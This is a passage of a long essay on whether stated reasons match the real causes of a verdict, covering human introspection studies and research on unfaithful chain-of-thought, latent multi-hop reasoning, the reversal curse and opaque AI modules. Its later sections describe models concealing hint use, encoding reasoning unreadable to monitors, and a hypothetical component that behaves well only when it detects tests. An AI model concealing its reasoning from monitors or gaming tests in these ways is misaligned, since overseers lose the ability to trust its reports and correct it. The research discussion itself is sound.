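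The test can mislead in both directions. A verdict may survive the loss of a real reason because a second reason also supports it, as when a patient's allergy is in his file and he has also told a nurse about it. Someone may also give up a verdict when an argument that never produced it is refuted. In one of Kulveit's examples, somebody feels that a popular system for organising tasks would not help a certain person. When a friend asks why, he cites two Twitter threads about related research. He gives in when the friend objects that the studies are weak, although his feeling may have come from experience with many similar people.

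The test shows what a verdict rests on now, which may not be what produced it. To find out what produced it, someone has to vary the possible causes and see which ones change the verdict. Psychologists have done this with human choices for decades.

### How people explain their choices

Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a survey in which 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

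In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named a detergent. Across eight such tasks, learning the relevant pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students gave reasons such as Tide being the best-known brand or their mothers using it. When the researchers suggested that the word pairs might have had an effect, about a third agreed that they probably had. But for some of the answers nobody agreed, and for others far more students claimed an effect than the pairs could have influenced.

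Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. He asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling too far apart to hold at once. The hardest solution to find was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Maier had earlier given some participants another hint, twirling a weight on a cord, which he had found didn't help. All of them credited this useless hint and denied that the useful one had played any part.

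Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people infer the causes of such verdicts from general beliefs about what usually influences choices of that kind, rather than observing how they reach them. If the real cause is obvious, they will infer it correctly, but they still will not have observed it.

One of their studies supports this explanation particularly well. They gave 152 students a scene from a novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Removing a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies made no detectable difference to the emotional effect readers reported. Yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the effect. Students who had not read it predicted almost the same influence, so the first group could have given their answers without any special knowledge of their own reactions.

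These experiments cannot show how often people are wrong about their reasons in ordinary life. Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected participants to be mistaken. They add that they were no better than the participants at predicting which factors would matter.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the stocking study does not test introspection of the decision process, because it asks about the causes of that process. On this view, a shopper might know that she compared the pairs from left to right and liked the last one best, without knowing that the order influenced her. This is a fair point about introspection, but someone who asks for her reasons usually wants to know what led her to choose that pair, and she would still get that wrong.

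Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Across five studies with 1,144 people in total, the main task was to make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films, each described by nine attributes such as size or quality of plot. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers estimated the real weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices. The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 for films.

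Participants might have inferred their weights from their remembered choices, as an outsider could. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for accurate answers. The observers were less accurate than the participants, which suggests that the participants had some direct knowledge of their own reasons. Morris and colleagues also criticise earlier researchers for assuming that everybody weighs all the attributes together. Only 40% of their participants did so, and the rest used shortcuts, such as considering just one attribute. Earlier researchers could therefore have counted a truthful report of a shortcut as an error.

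These results are compatible with the stocking study. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of attributes that were plausible reasons for a choice, but the position of a pair of stockings is not a plausible reason to think it well made. People seem to be much better at reporting the influence of considerations they know they are weighing than the influence of factors they would never suspect.

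### Explaining a choice that someone else made

Experimenters can more easily show that a stated reason is false if they know the speaker could not have had access to the real one. To treat severe epilepsy, surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes a well-known experiment with such a split-brain patient. Experimenters showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere, which controls speech and the right hand, and a snow scene to his right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. He then pointed to related pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

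According to *Creative brains*, when the experimenters asked why he had pointed to the shovel, he explained that one needs a shovel to clean the chicken coop, instead of saying he had no idea. In a similar case described in *A little history goes a long way*, experimenters showed the words "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and said he had needed to stretch.

In the standard interpretation, the speaking hemisphere is like a reasoner that receives a module's verdict without its grounds. It has access to the shovel and the chicken claw, and produces an explanation that connects them. But de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, caution against treating the two hemispheres as completely isolated. Few patients have taken part in this research, and their abilities differ. Split-brain patients can report, even in words, that something has appeared, wherever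 it is in their field of vision. When they said in early experiments that they had seen nothing, they may have meant only that they could not identify it. It is therefore less certain what the speaking hemisphere knew, but the explanation about the chicken coop still left out the snow.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) produced a similar situation in people with ordinary brains. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, they asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two faces, 15 times each. On three of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting the swaps they mentioned later, they detected at most 26%.

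In most of the other trials, people explained a choice they had not made. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as explanations of real choices. Some explanations cited a feature that only the substituted face had, such as dark hair when the participant had chosen a blonde woman. A few others still fitted the original face. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

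Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note that researchers have replicated choice blindness in several domains. The detection rate varies widely. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants noticed 40.5% of the changes. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents mentioned about one change in ten at the time but more than half afterwards.

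This difference raises the possibility that people notice the swap and play along. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 41 people who chose between colour photographs on a computer. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers revealed the manipulation after the experiment and asked which trials it had affected, participants correctly identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils had also widened on those trials, as pupils tend to do when people are surprised. Of the ten people who had never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing them anyway.

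Many of these explanations were not sincere rationalisations, because someone who knowingly invents a reason to be cooperative is not mistaken about herself. Johansson had told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment ruled out mere reluctance to speak up. The evidence from Grassi and colleagues is also weaker for faces. In their second experiment, 23 participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not reported. Pupils widened in that experiment too, but a pupil may respond to something the person never becomes aware of. Choice blindness probably does occur with faces, though less often than the 13% figure suggests.

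The motive may not matter much to a listener. The explanations sounded just as good whether or not the person had made the choice, so fluency and confidence are poor evidence that a reason is faithful.

### Planted hints in language models

Language models also give explanations that do not match what produced their answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the total while a parallel one determined that the last digit was 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

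The schoolbook method justifies the answer but is wrong as a causal explanation of it. An engineer who believed the explanation would look for mistakes in a carrying step that the model had not used. The description most likely comes from text in which people explain how they add. If so, the model's explanation would resemble those that Nisbett and Wilson studied, because it would come from general knowledge about addition rather than a record of this particular calculation.

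The model gave that explanation after it had answered. Reasoning models write out their steps before answering, so one might expect the steps to be more faithful. Researchers test this by planting hints, as follows:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a hint that points to one of the wrong options.
3. If the model switches to that option, they count the hint as having influenced it.
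4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint and found that, when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these results and extends the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly more faithful.

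Young measured acknowledgement in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning presented the answer as depending on the hint. The second searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as a reference to a professor, and counted any match as acknowledgement. Three other models then judged the cases without a match. The table leaves out the sixth hint, which only changed the order of the options.

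| Content of the hint | Acknowledged, by the first method | Acknowledged, by the second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

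The two results for the professor differ widely, probably because the reasoning often mentioned the professor's view but then gave other reasons for the same answer. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its result in the earlier study. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. A model's faithfulness score therefore means little without the details of the test.

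The final answer a user sees may be less faithful than the full reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression, but final answers are usually much shorter and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

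Training can make matters worse. Young cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that when training led models to exploit hints more often, the models acknowledged doing so in their reasoning less than 2% of the time. In a study by Cornish and Rogers that Young also cites, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examines ordinary test questions. One sign of unfaithfulness it describes is a model giving the same answer to contradictory questions. Suppose a model answers yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and also yes when asked whether it is shorter, with a different argument each time. At least one of those arguments was probably fitted to the answer. Models trained to reason at length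 were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

Some of the evidence is more favourable. Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) note in *Self-Interpretability* that leading models can sometimes accurately report simple facts about how they choose, such as whether developers have trained them to seek risks. The accuracy of such reports apparently depends on the question, as it does with people.

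### Steps that the answer needs

A planted hint gives the model an answer without further steps, so any steps it writes may play no part in producing that answer. But a model that cannot multiply two nine-digit numbers directly has to write down partial products and use them to get the result. An error in one of them is therefore probably an error in the actual computation.

Comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps gives a first indication of whether it needs them. If it answers 95% of questions correctly with steps and 5% without, it gets at least 90% of the questions right only with steps. If the figures are 95% and 93%, the steps may make a difference on as few as 2% of the questions, and the model could have written the rest of its reasoning to fit answers it already had.

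A more direct method is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes, which is another form of the refutation test. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it. The model could still reach the correct answer. This does not prove that the model ignored its original steps, because it may have noticed and corrected an inserted error. But if the answer changes to match the error, the model was using that step.

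Even when a model needs written steps to reach an answer, those steps may omit something that influenced it. A model that assesses loans might need to write out an applicant's income and debts to calculate what he can afford, and still be influenced by his surname without mentioning it. Young also cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode information in their reasoning in a form that human readers cannot interpret. Training can also remove the need for written steps, as it did for the small model that learned to multiply without them.

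Baker and colleagues argue, in another paper that Young discusses, that written reasoning can still be useful for monitoring a system if it reveals enough of the behaviour that matters. A monitor that looks for signs of cheating does not need a complete account of how the model found its answer. But further training could make the written reasoning less informative, so it is uncertain how long such monitoring will remain practical.

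### The dispute over demanding reasons

If people and models so readily produce false reasons, insisting on reasons for every verdict may be a mistake. Kulveit objects that a strong norm of giving reasons encourages people to invent arguments that hide where their conclusions came from. It also makes their decisions worse, as a Go grandmaster would play worse if he chose only the moves he could best justify. And it can lead people to discard a good intuition because someone refuted their weak argument for it, as happened with the Twitter threads.

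He uses AlphaGo to show how easy it is to produce such arguments. Engineers could have the program search for a few lines of play that agree with its network's score and present these as the explanation. A viewer might find them convincing but would understand only superficially why the network gave that score.

In a footnote, Kulveit adds that the later AlphaZero's network does not use tree search when playing. This is misleading, because AlphaZero as a whole does search when it plays, and search contributes much of such a program's strength. The chess network that learned from Stockfish's estimates and played without search would have been a better example.

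Experiments by Timothy Wilson, Nisbett's co-author, and Jonathan Schooler (1991) provide some support for the second objection. They had students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Students who only rated the jams agreed fairly well with the experts, with an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. In a second experiment, students who analysed their reasons were less inclined to choose the university courses that earlier students had recommended.

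These results show that giving reasons can change a judgement, apparently for the worse if the experts are the right standard. But a student who disagrees with the experts may still have picked the jam she enjoys most. People also rarely need to describe the taste of jam, so the effect may be smaller where they are used to weighing stated considerations, as with the homes in the study by Morris and colleagues. The experiments also did not test what happens when somebody else examines the reasons and finds a mistake.

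Kulveit proposes that people explain an intuition by describing its training and track record instead of inventing an argument. The person who doubts the system for organising tasks could say that his feeling is probably based on a hundred people he has met on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time. This is more honest than citing the threads, but it leaves out how often such systems fail. If they fail for 60% of people, a feeling that is right 55% of the time is less accurate than predicting failure for everyone.

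Others hold that AI systems, at least, should offer arguments people can check rather than opaque wisdom, partly because Kulveit's alternative works less well for machines. Most listeners know roughly what it means to have played Go at national level, but they can infer much less about what a network has learned from a description of its training data. A system may also have a good record because its cases were easy, or because it gives good advice until the stakes are high enough for it to pursue some other aim. A proof that passes an independent check, by contrast, establishes its conclusion whatever the aims of the system that found it.

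A convincing argument may not be a checkable one. Suppose a system can find a convincing argument for 100% of true conclusions and 80% of false ones. Such an argument has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25, and would raise a reader's probability for the conclusion from 50% to about 56%. KataGo wrongly evaluated a ring of stones as safe, and could presumably have supported that evaluation with many lines of play in which the ring survived. An argument is much better evidence if someone with an interest in refuting it has searched for a refutation, such as a reply that kills the ring, and failed to find one.

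Both sides can agree that admitting there is no argument is better than inventing one, but they disagree about what to do when no checkable argument exists. Kulveit thinks it is right to rely on an intuition that outperforms explicit reasoning, which is reasonable for a Go player whose results anyone can look up. But he also applies this view to disagreements about AI safety, such as those between Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, which he thinks often come down to taste. He compares a newcomer to a novice who watches two grandmasters disagree about a position and cannot settle it by having them play each other. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky has a record of outcomes on the question that divides them, so describing how their intuitions were trained and how well they have performed would not tell the newcomer which of them to believe.

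## What the rest of the system loses

An intuition module that is always right can still be less useful to the reasoner than the same knowledge in a readable form. Without the readable form, the reasoner may keep conclusions whose premises have changed, count the same evidence twice or, like GUIDON, be unable to teach what it relies on. It also cannot freely combine the module's facts, put them to new uses, trace a wrong verdict to its source, or find out whether the module pursues an aim of its own.

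One reply is that these losses are only practical, because a complete table of the module's output for every input would fully describe its behaviour. Nobody could compile such a table for Go, which has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, but the reasoner might be able to learn what it needs from enough well-chosen tests, depending on which loss they are meant to make up for.

### Facts that a model knows but cannot join

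Suppose a database contains the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that Yoko Ono married John Lennon. A program can work out who married the performer of "Imagine", even if nobody has mentioned the two facts together. A language model can often state both facts but fail to combine them unless it writes out the middle step, Lennon's name.

Real facts make poor tests of this, because the combined answer may have appeared in the model's training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) therefore invented 693 trios of a person, a spouse and the city where the spouse was born. They trained four existing models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on separate statements such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", each in 30 wordings. For 450 of the trios, the training also included the combined question, "In which city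 was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn to answer questions of this kind. They then tested the models on the combined questions for the other 243 trios.

The models recalled the single facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write out the spouse's name first. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two models whose probabilities the researchers could measure gave the correct city about the same probability as a city from another question.

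One possible cause is the order in which a model looks things up. A language model processes its input in a series of layers. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an earlier layer than Russ's marriage, it identifies Hay too late to look up her birthplace. Balesni and colleagues tested this by training facts like Russ's marriage into the lower layers of Llama 3 and facts like Hay's birthplace into higher ones, but the model still failed. They also point out that about half the facts should have been in the right order by chance, so order alone would have left accuracy at around 50%.

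Llama 3 had some success joining two facts when both were in the same training document or in the prompt, and when one of them was real. For example, the researchers taught it that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created that language. Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered roughly 64% of the combined questions if it had always joined the facts it could recall. It answered about 20% without written steps.

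*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on a small network trained from scratch on artificial facts. The network learned every fact individually, but only some of the facts also appeared in training questions that combined two facts. It could later answer new combined questions if the second fact had appeared in such a question during training. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance however long the training went on.

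The researchers found that the network had correctly identified the middle item by the fifth of its eight layers, but the upper layers then failed to look up the second fact. For a single question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to convert it into output, so training on single facts never teaches the upper layers to look anything up. The researchers solved the problem by running the input twice through the same four layers, which let the network use its lookup procedure again for the second step.

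This may also explain why Llama 3 could use Scala but not Hay. Ordinary text probably contains many passages where a reader must identify Scala from a description and then use some fact about it, but none of the training text used Hay this way.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar limit in ordinary English. They trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. For some people, the training text also combined facts, for example by giving the birthday of a person's friend. With the most effective of nine versions of this extra text, a model correctly answered 76% of two-step questions about people who had appeared in such combinations but not in its practice questions. For people who had appeared only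 in separate biographies, it correctly answered 82% of one-step questions but 1% of two-step questions. It also answered only 1% of three-step questions about either group, so it had apparently learned particular connections rather than a general method of joining facts.

Storing every combination in advance is not a realistic substitute for such a method. The biographies contain 800,000 facts. Because each person has a friend and an enemy, there are 1.2 million two-step questions about attributes, 2.4 million three-step questions and about 307 million ten-step questions. A program that can read the facts can answer all of these without storing anything more.

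Larger models seem to do better. Balesni and colleagues compared leading models on real facts and found that the gap between answers with and without written steps may be narrowing as models grow, though memorised answers could account for some of this. They also cite a 2025 analysis of Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both two-step reasoning and shortcuts inside the model. Karmim and colleagues argue that size cannot make up for missing combinations in the training text, but the largest model they tested had 774 million parameters, tiny by current standards. Neither study shows how often the leading models of late 2026 fail in this way.

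Outside tests can reveal which combinations of facts a module gets wrong, and the reasoner can often avoid these errors by querying one fact at a time and combining the answers itself. But this works only if the reasoner can identify which facts it needs. A physician who never suspects that a patient's blood-pressure drug is causing his cough will not ask the module about that drug's side effects. In return, a module that has learned the right connections answers at once, and nobody has to select the relevant facts for it.

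### Facts that work in only one direction

A model that learns a fact in one order may even be unable to recall it in the other. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne". The model could give the name from the description, the order used in training, 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. For other facts, which began with the name in training, it never gave the right name from the description, and it assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one.

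The same pattern appeared with real people. GPT-4 could identify a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, for example that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. It could identify the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold personal information, but Llama models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity. Models can reverse a fact without this difficulty when it is in the prompt.

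*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) counts a failure only if the answer to the reversed question follows from what the model learned. "A robin is a bird", for example, does not imply "a bird is a robin". Training on more text does not solve the problem. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, say that the curse persists after training on trillions of words and word fragments, because a few things are very common in text and most are rare. A rare fact may therefore appear in only one order. Their remedy is to train the model on each text both forwards and backwards, while keeping names intact.

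Other training methods hide some of the words and have the model fill them in from the words on both sides. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested two such methods on facts about fictional celebrities, and the models answered 86.4% and 45.0% of the reversed questions correctly. Accuracy fell to zero when the training never hid the name that the reversed question asked for. The models' internal activity for a fact was not especially close to their activity for its reverse, and a simple statistical test could not reliably distinguish such pairs from certain other pairs of facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although their test could have missed a more complicated connection.

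If they are right, a developer who corrects one direction may leave the other unchanged. External tests can detect this if they include every question in both directions, but passing the forward test is no evidence that a model will pass the reverse one.

### Questions that the training did not anticipate

A rat that is neither hungry nor thirsty will walk past food and water in a maze. If the experimenter puts it back when it is hungry, it goes quickly to the food. Psychologists call this latent learning, because the rat learned something it had no use for at the time. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke et al., 2025) argues that AI systems mostly lack this ability, and that the reversal curse is one example. A model that has learned to answer "Who did Plato teach?" has seen the information it needs to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", but training has stored that information in a form that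 suits the first question.

Lampinen and colleagues improved results on many such tasks by giving the model the relevant original text again with each new question. Their experiments used an ideal retrieval system that always found the right text, which a real one may not. The method also requires someone to have kept the text, and it does not apply when the useful knowledge is a pattern the network found across thousands of examples and that no single text contains.

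Paul Christiano calls knowledge of this second kind "inaccessible information" if a model has it but nobody can check the model's answers about it. In *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information*, Alex Flint imagines people who have machine learning but have never discovered Newton's laws. They train a network on a few hundred days of observations, and it accurately predicts the positions of the planets. They would also like to know why the planets move as they do, but they cannot read the law of gravity from the network's millions of numbers.

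Knowing the law would let them answer questions that the network's output can't settle. For example, they could work out that a planet four times as far from the Sun as the Earth is would take eight years to orbit it, or how far a thrown stone would travel. The network outputs only the positions of the planets it was trained on.

The obvious solution is to train the network to describe the law in words as well. But nobody in this world knows the true law, so the trainers can reward a description only for being short and plausible and for coming with accurate predictions. Let L(x, y) be the penalty they give to answer y to question x, based only on things they can check. Christiano's worry is that the network will learn what he calls the instrumental policy, which is to give whatever answer has the lowest penalty. If h(x) is the honest answer, then

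min<sub>y</sub> L(x, y) ≤ L(x, h(x)).

The honest answer can therefore at best tie with the instrumental one. Training favours a false description whenever it seems more plausible than the truth.

One commenter reasonably doubts that the network would have discovered Newton's laws, since ancient astronomers made predictions about the sky without them. If the network has only learned a complicated scheme that fits the known planets, it contains no law for anyone to extract. People who see only its predictions may be unable to tell whether it has learned Newton's laws or such a scheme.

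Flint thinks the difficulty comes from how people build such systems. They define a large set of possible programs, choose a way to score them, and search for one that scores well. In contrast, people design chopsticks and aeroplanes, with an account of why each part should work. He takes Christiano's argument as a strong case against relying on search alone, and says that finding out whether a model is honest requires looking inside it. Christiano replied that search currently outperforms design by a wide margin in AI, and that nobody has a record of competitive designs to build on. He was more hopeful that AI systems might become good designers.

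Christiano's description of the field still holds in 2026, because the leading systems are trained networks. Another commenter points out that design would not remove the problem completely, because people who understood every part of a system when they switched it on might no longer understand it after it had learned new concepts from a book.

More testing would help with the planets, because people can check a description of gravity, for example by using it to predict the path of a new comet. A description that merely sounded plausible would probably fail. Testing would help less with another of Christiano's examples, the difference between what Alice will say and what she is thinking, because two accounts of her thoughts may imply the same words and actions in every observable situation. The opaque network gives people predictions they can use now, perhaps centuries before anyone discovers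 the theory.

### Tracing a failure to a faulty belief

When a verdict turns out to be wrong, recorded reasons can help people find what to correct. *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1985) shows how, using the Dipmeter Advisor, a program from the oilfield company Schlumberger that infers the structure of rock around a borehole from the tilt of its layers. One of the program's rules identifies "late" faults, which formed after the surrounding rock had become compact. Such a fault distorts only a thin region of rock, which appears in the data as a short "red pattern". The rule therefore requires a red pattern less than 50 feet long above the fault.

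The researchers wrote out the justification for this rule as a network of about 65 beliefs. For each link, they recorded which kinds of error in one belief could cause which kinds of error in the next. They also marked some beliefs as true by definition and others as theory, statistics or default assumptions. Suppose the program reports an ordinary fault and the user says that it is a late one. A component called the Critic then proceeds as follows:

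1. It finds that the late-fault rule would have given the right answer but did not apply, because the red pattern was longer than 50 feet. The user confirms that the pattern itself is correct, so the limit must be too strict for this case.
2. It looks at the beliefs that support the limit. It excludes those that are true by definition and sets aside those that belong to the geological theory, which it will question only if it finds no other explanation.
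3. The rule assumes that the borehole has not caved in, that the tool is working and that the rock layers are intact. If any of these assumptions were false, the pattern would be shorter than expected. None of them can explain a pattern that is too long, so the Critic excludes all three.
4. The remaining beliefs concern the size and angle of the distorted region. Its length along the borehole is its thickness divided by the cosine of its angle. The rule assumes a thickness of at most 13 feet and an angle of at most 75 degrees, and 13 / cos 75° is about 50 feet. At least one of these two figures is probably too low.

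The Critic then tries to measure the thickness and angle in this case. If it cannot, it ranks the two explanations by how well supported each figure was. Once it finds the faulty belief, it does not always need to change the rule. If the angle is a rare exception, it may be better to update the statistics and leave the limit at 50 feet.

The justification also includes the fact that both figures come from faults in the Gulf Coast region. The rule omits this condition because it rarely matters, but a geologist who works elsewhere can see from the justification which figures to reconsider.

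Now suppose a neural network has learned to recognise late faults from past surveys and makes the same mistake. None of its internal numbers stands for a thickness of 13 feet, so developers cannot trace the mistake to a single belief. They would usually add similar cases to the training data and retrain the network, which changes many numbers and may alter correct verdicts. They also cannot be sure the network has learned the general lesson, as KataGo's losses to new ring attacks showed.

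Someone could narrow down the fault from outside by giving the network artificial surveys with red patterns of 40, 45, 50 and 55 feet and seeing where its verdict changed. But the result would not show why the limit was there. Raising either the assumed thickness to 15 feet or the assumed angle to 77 degrees moves the limit to about 58 feet, so tests of pattern length alone cannot distinguish the two corrections. The difference matters if other verdicts depend on the thickness but not on the angle.

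However, writing out 65 beliefs to justify every rule would take specialists a great deal of time, while a network can learn from past surveys without anyone stating any beliefs. Smith and colleagues also admit that the rule is strictly false. A correct version would need many more conditions, including the fault's angle, which users typically do not know. They call such rules "convenient falsehoods" because they are simple enough to use and accurate enough to avoid disaster. An opaque module also gives up some accuracy for ease of use, but without a list of its simplifications.

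### Components with aims of their own

The wrong verdicts discussed so far were mistakes. But a component might also pursue an aim, meaning that it selects its outputs according to whether they will bring about some result. AlphaGo Zero's network does not seem to do this, because it only evaluates the position it receives. A component that makes plans does, and its aim may differ from the whole system's.

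When a system divides up its work, a component can pursue its own goal at the expense of the whole. For example, if a system that builds houses has a separate component designed only to make good stairs, that component may use space the bedrooms need. Giving it the goal of building a good house would avoid this, but it would then have to consider everything the main system considers, and dividing the work would save nothing. The main system also has to judge the component by what it can observe. If it rewards the component for reporting that the stairs are safe, the component may produce convincing reports without making the stairs safe.

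Training can also produce such a component without anybody intending it. It keeps whatever performs well, and for a hard enough task this may be a program that itself searches for ways to achieve some aim. AI safety researchers call such a program a mesa-optimizer. Its aim only has to lead to good performance during training, so it may differ from what the developers wanted. Evolution similarly favoured organisms that left many descendants, but the people it produced want many other things and often use contraception.

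Testing is a weak safeguard here. If a module passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the result gives 95% confidence that it fails in fewer than one case in a thousand, provided the tests resemble the cases it will meet in use. A module that can detect tests may break this condition. It could perform well whenever it detected one, because good results keep it in use, and pursue a different aim afterwards. Its failures would then be concentrated in the untested cases, possibly the most important ones.

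Watching what a program does can tell us much less about its safety than reading its code. Suppose a program is safe only if it prints nothing but 1s. Some programs print 1s for a very long time and then print a 0. To be certain about an unknown program by observation alone, someone would have to wait as long as the longest such delay among programs of the same length, and this delay grows with program length faster than any function a computer can calculate. But anyone who can read the code of a short program that repeats "print 1" can see at once that it is safe.

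Being able to read only part of a system may not be enough to find harmful plans. A system might have a small core that people can inspect and a large external computer on which the core can run programs. The core learns to write programs that make the whole system more capable, and these programs learn to improve themselves further. An inspector who looks for harmful plans in the core may find only a general reason for running a certain program, because the planning takes place in the program itself, which the inspector cannot read.

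This scenario is theoretical, but the same problem could arise in any reasoner that relies heavily on an opaque module. Suppose a company uses a language model to organise deliveries and monitors its written steps, but the model gets its routes from a separate trained planner. The written steps might contain only a request for a plan and a decision to accept it, so the monitor could read all of them without learning what the planner was optimising for.

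Developers accept this risk because training can produce components that nobody knows how to design, and because a component that chooses its own means can solve problems they did not foresee. An independent check of the output, like the one Lean's kernel performs on proofs, reduces the risk. A delivery plan has no comparable check, since a plan that meets every stated requirement may still serve some other purpose. Someone would have to examine how the planner chose the plan to rule that out.

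## How much of a module's knowledge can be recovered

Asking a delivery planner what it is optimising for may not help, because training can reward answers that sound plausible whether or not they are true. Researchers have therefore tried other ways to recover a module's knowledge.

Attempts to recover a module's knowledge have had three aims: to read the module, which means finding out what it represents and uses; to state its knowledge in a form that people or programs can use without the module; and to give the reasoner access to that knowledge while it works. If a researcher found a pattern of activity in AlphaGo Zero's network that occurred whenever a group of stones was dead, the researcher would have read something from the network. A lesson that taught players to recognise such groups would state the knowledge, and a search that could look up the pattern would have access to it.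 Achieving one aim does not ensure the others. The researcher might find the pattern without being able to describe what triggers it, and the search would still receive only the network's move probabilities, p, and its value estimate, v.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero combines a network with a search that tries out moves, as AlphaZero does. Without the search, the network runs only once for each position, but it still has a rating above 2,600 on Lichess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for future moves inside the network to test whether it only matches patterns.

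Each of the network's 15 layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores on a particular square. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles in which only one move wins. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, information stored on h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

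They measured this effect with a method called activation patching:

1. They alter the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's preferred move changes a great deal but the weaker network's output hardly changes.
2. They run Leela on the altered position and save its activations.
3. They run Leela on the original position, but replace the activations for one square in one layer with the saved ones.
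4. They measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

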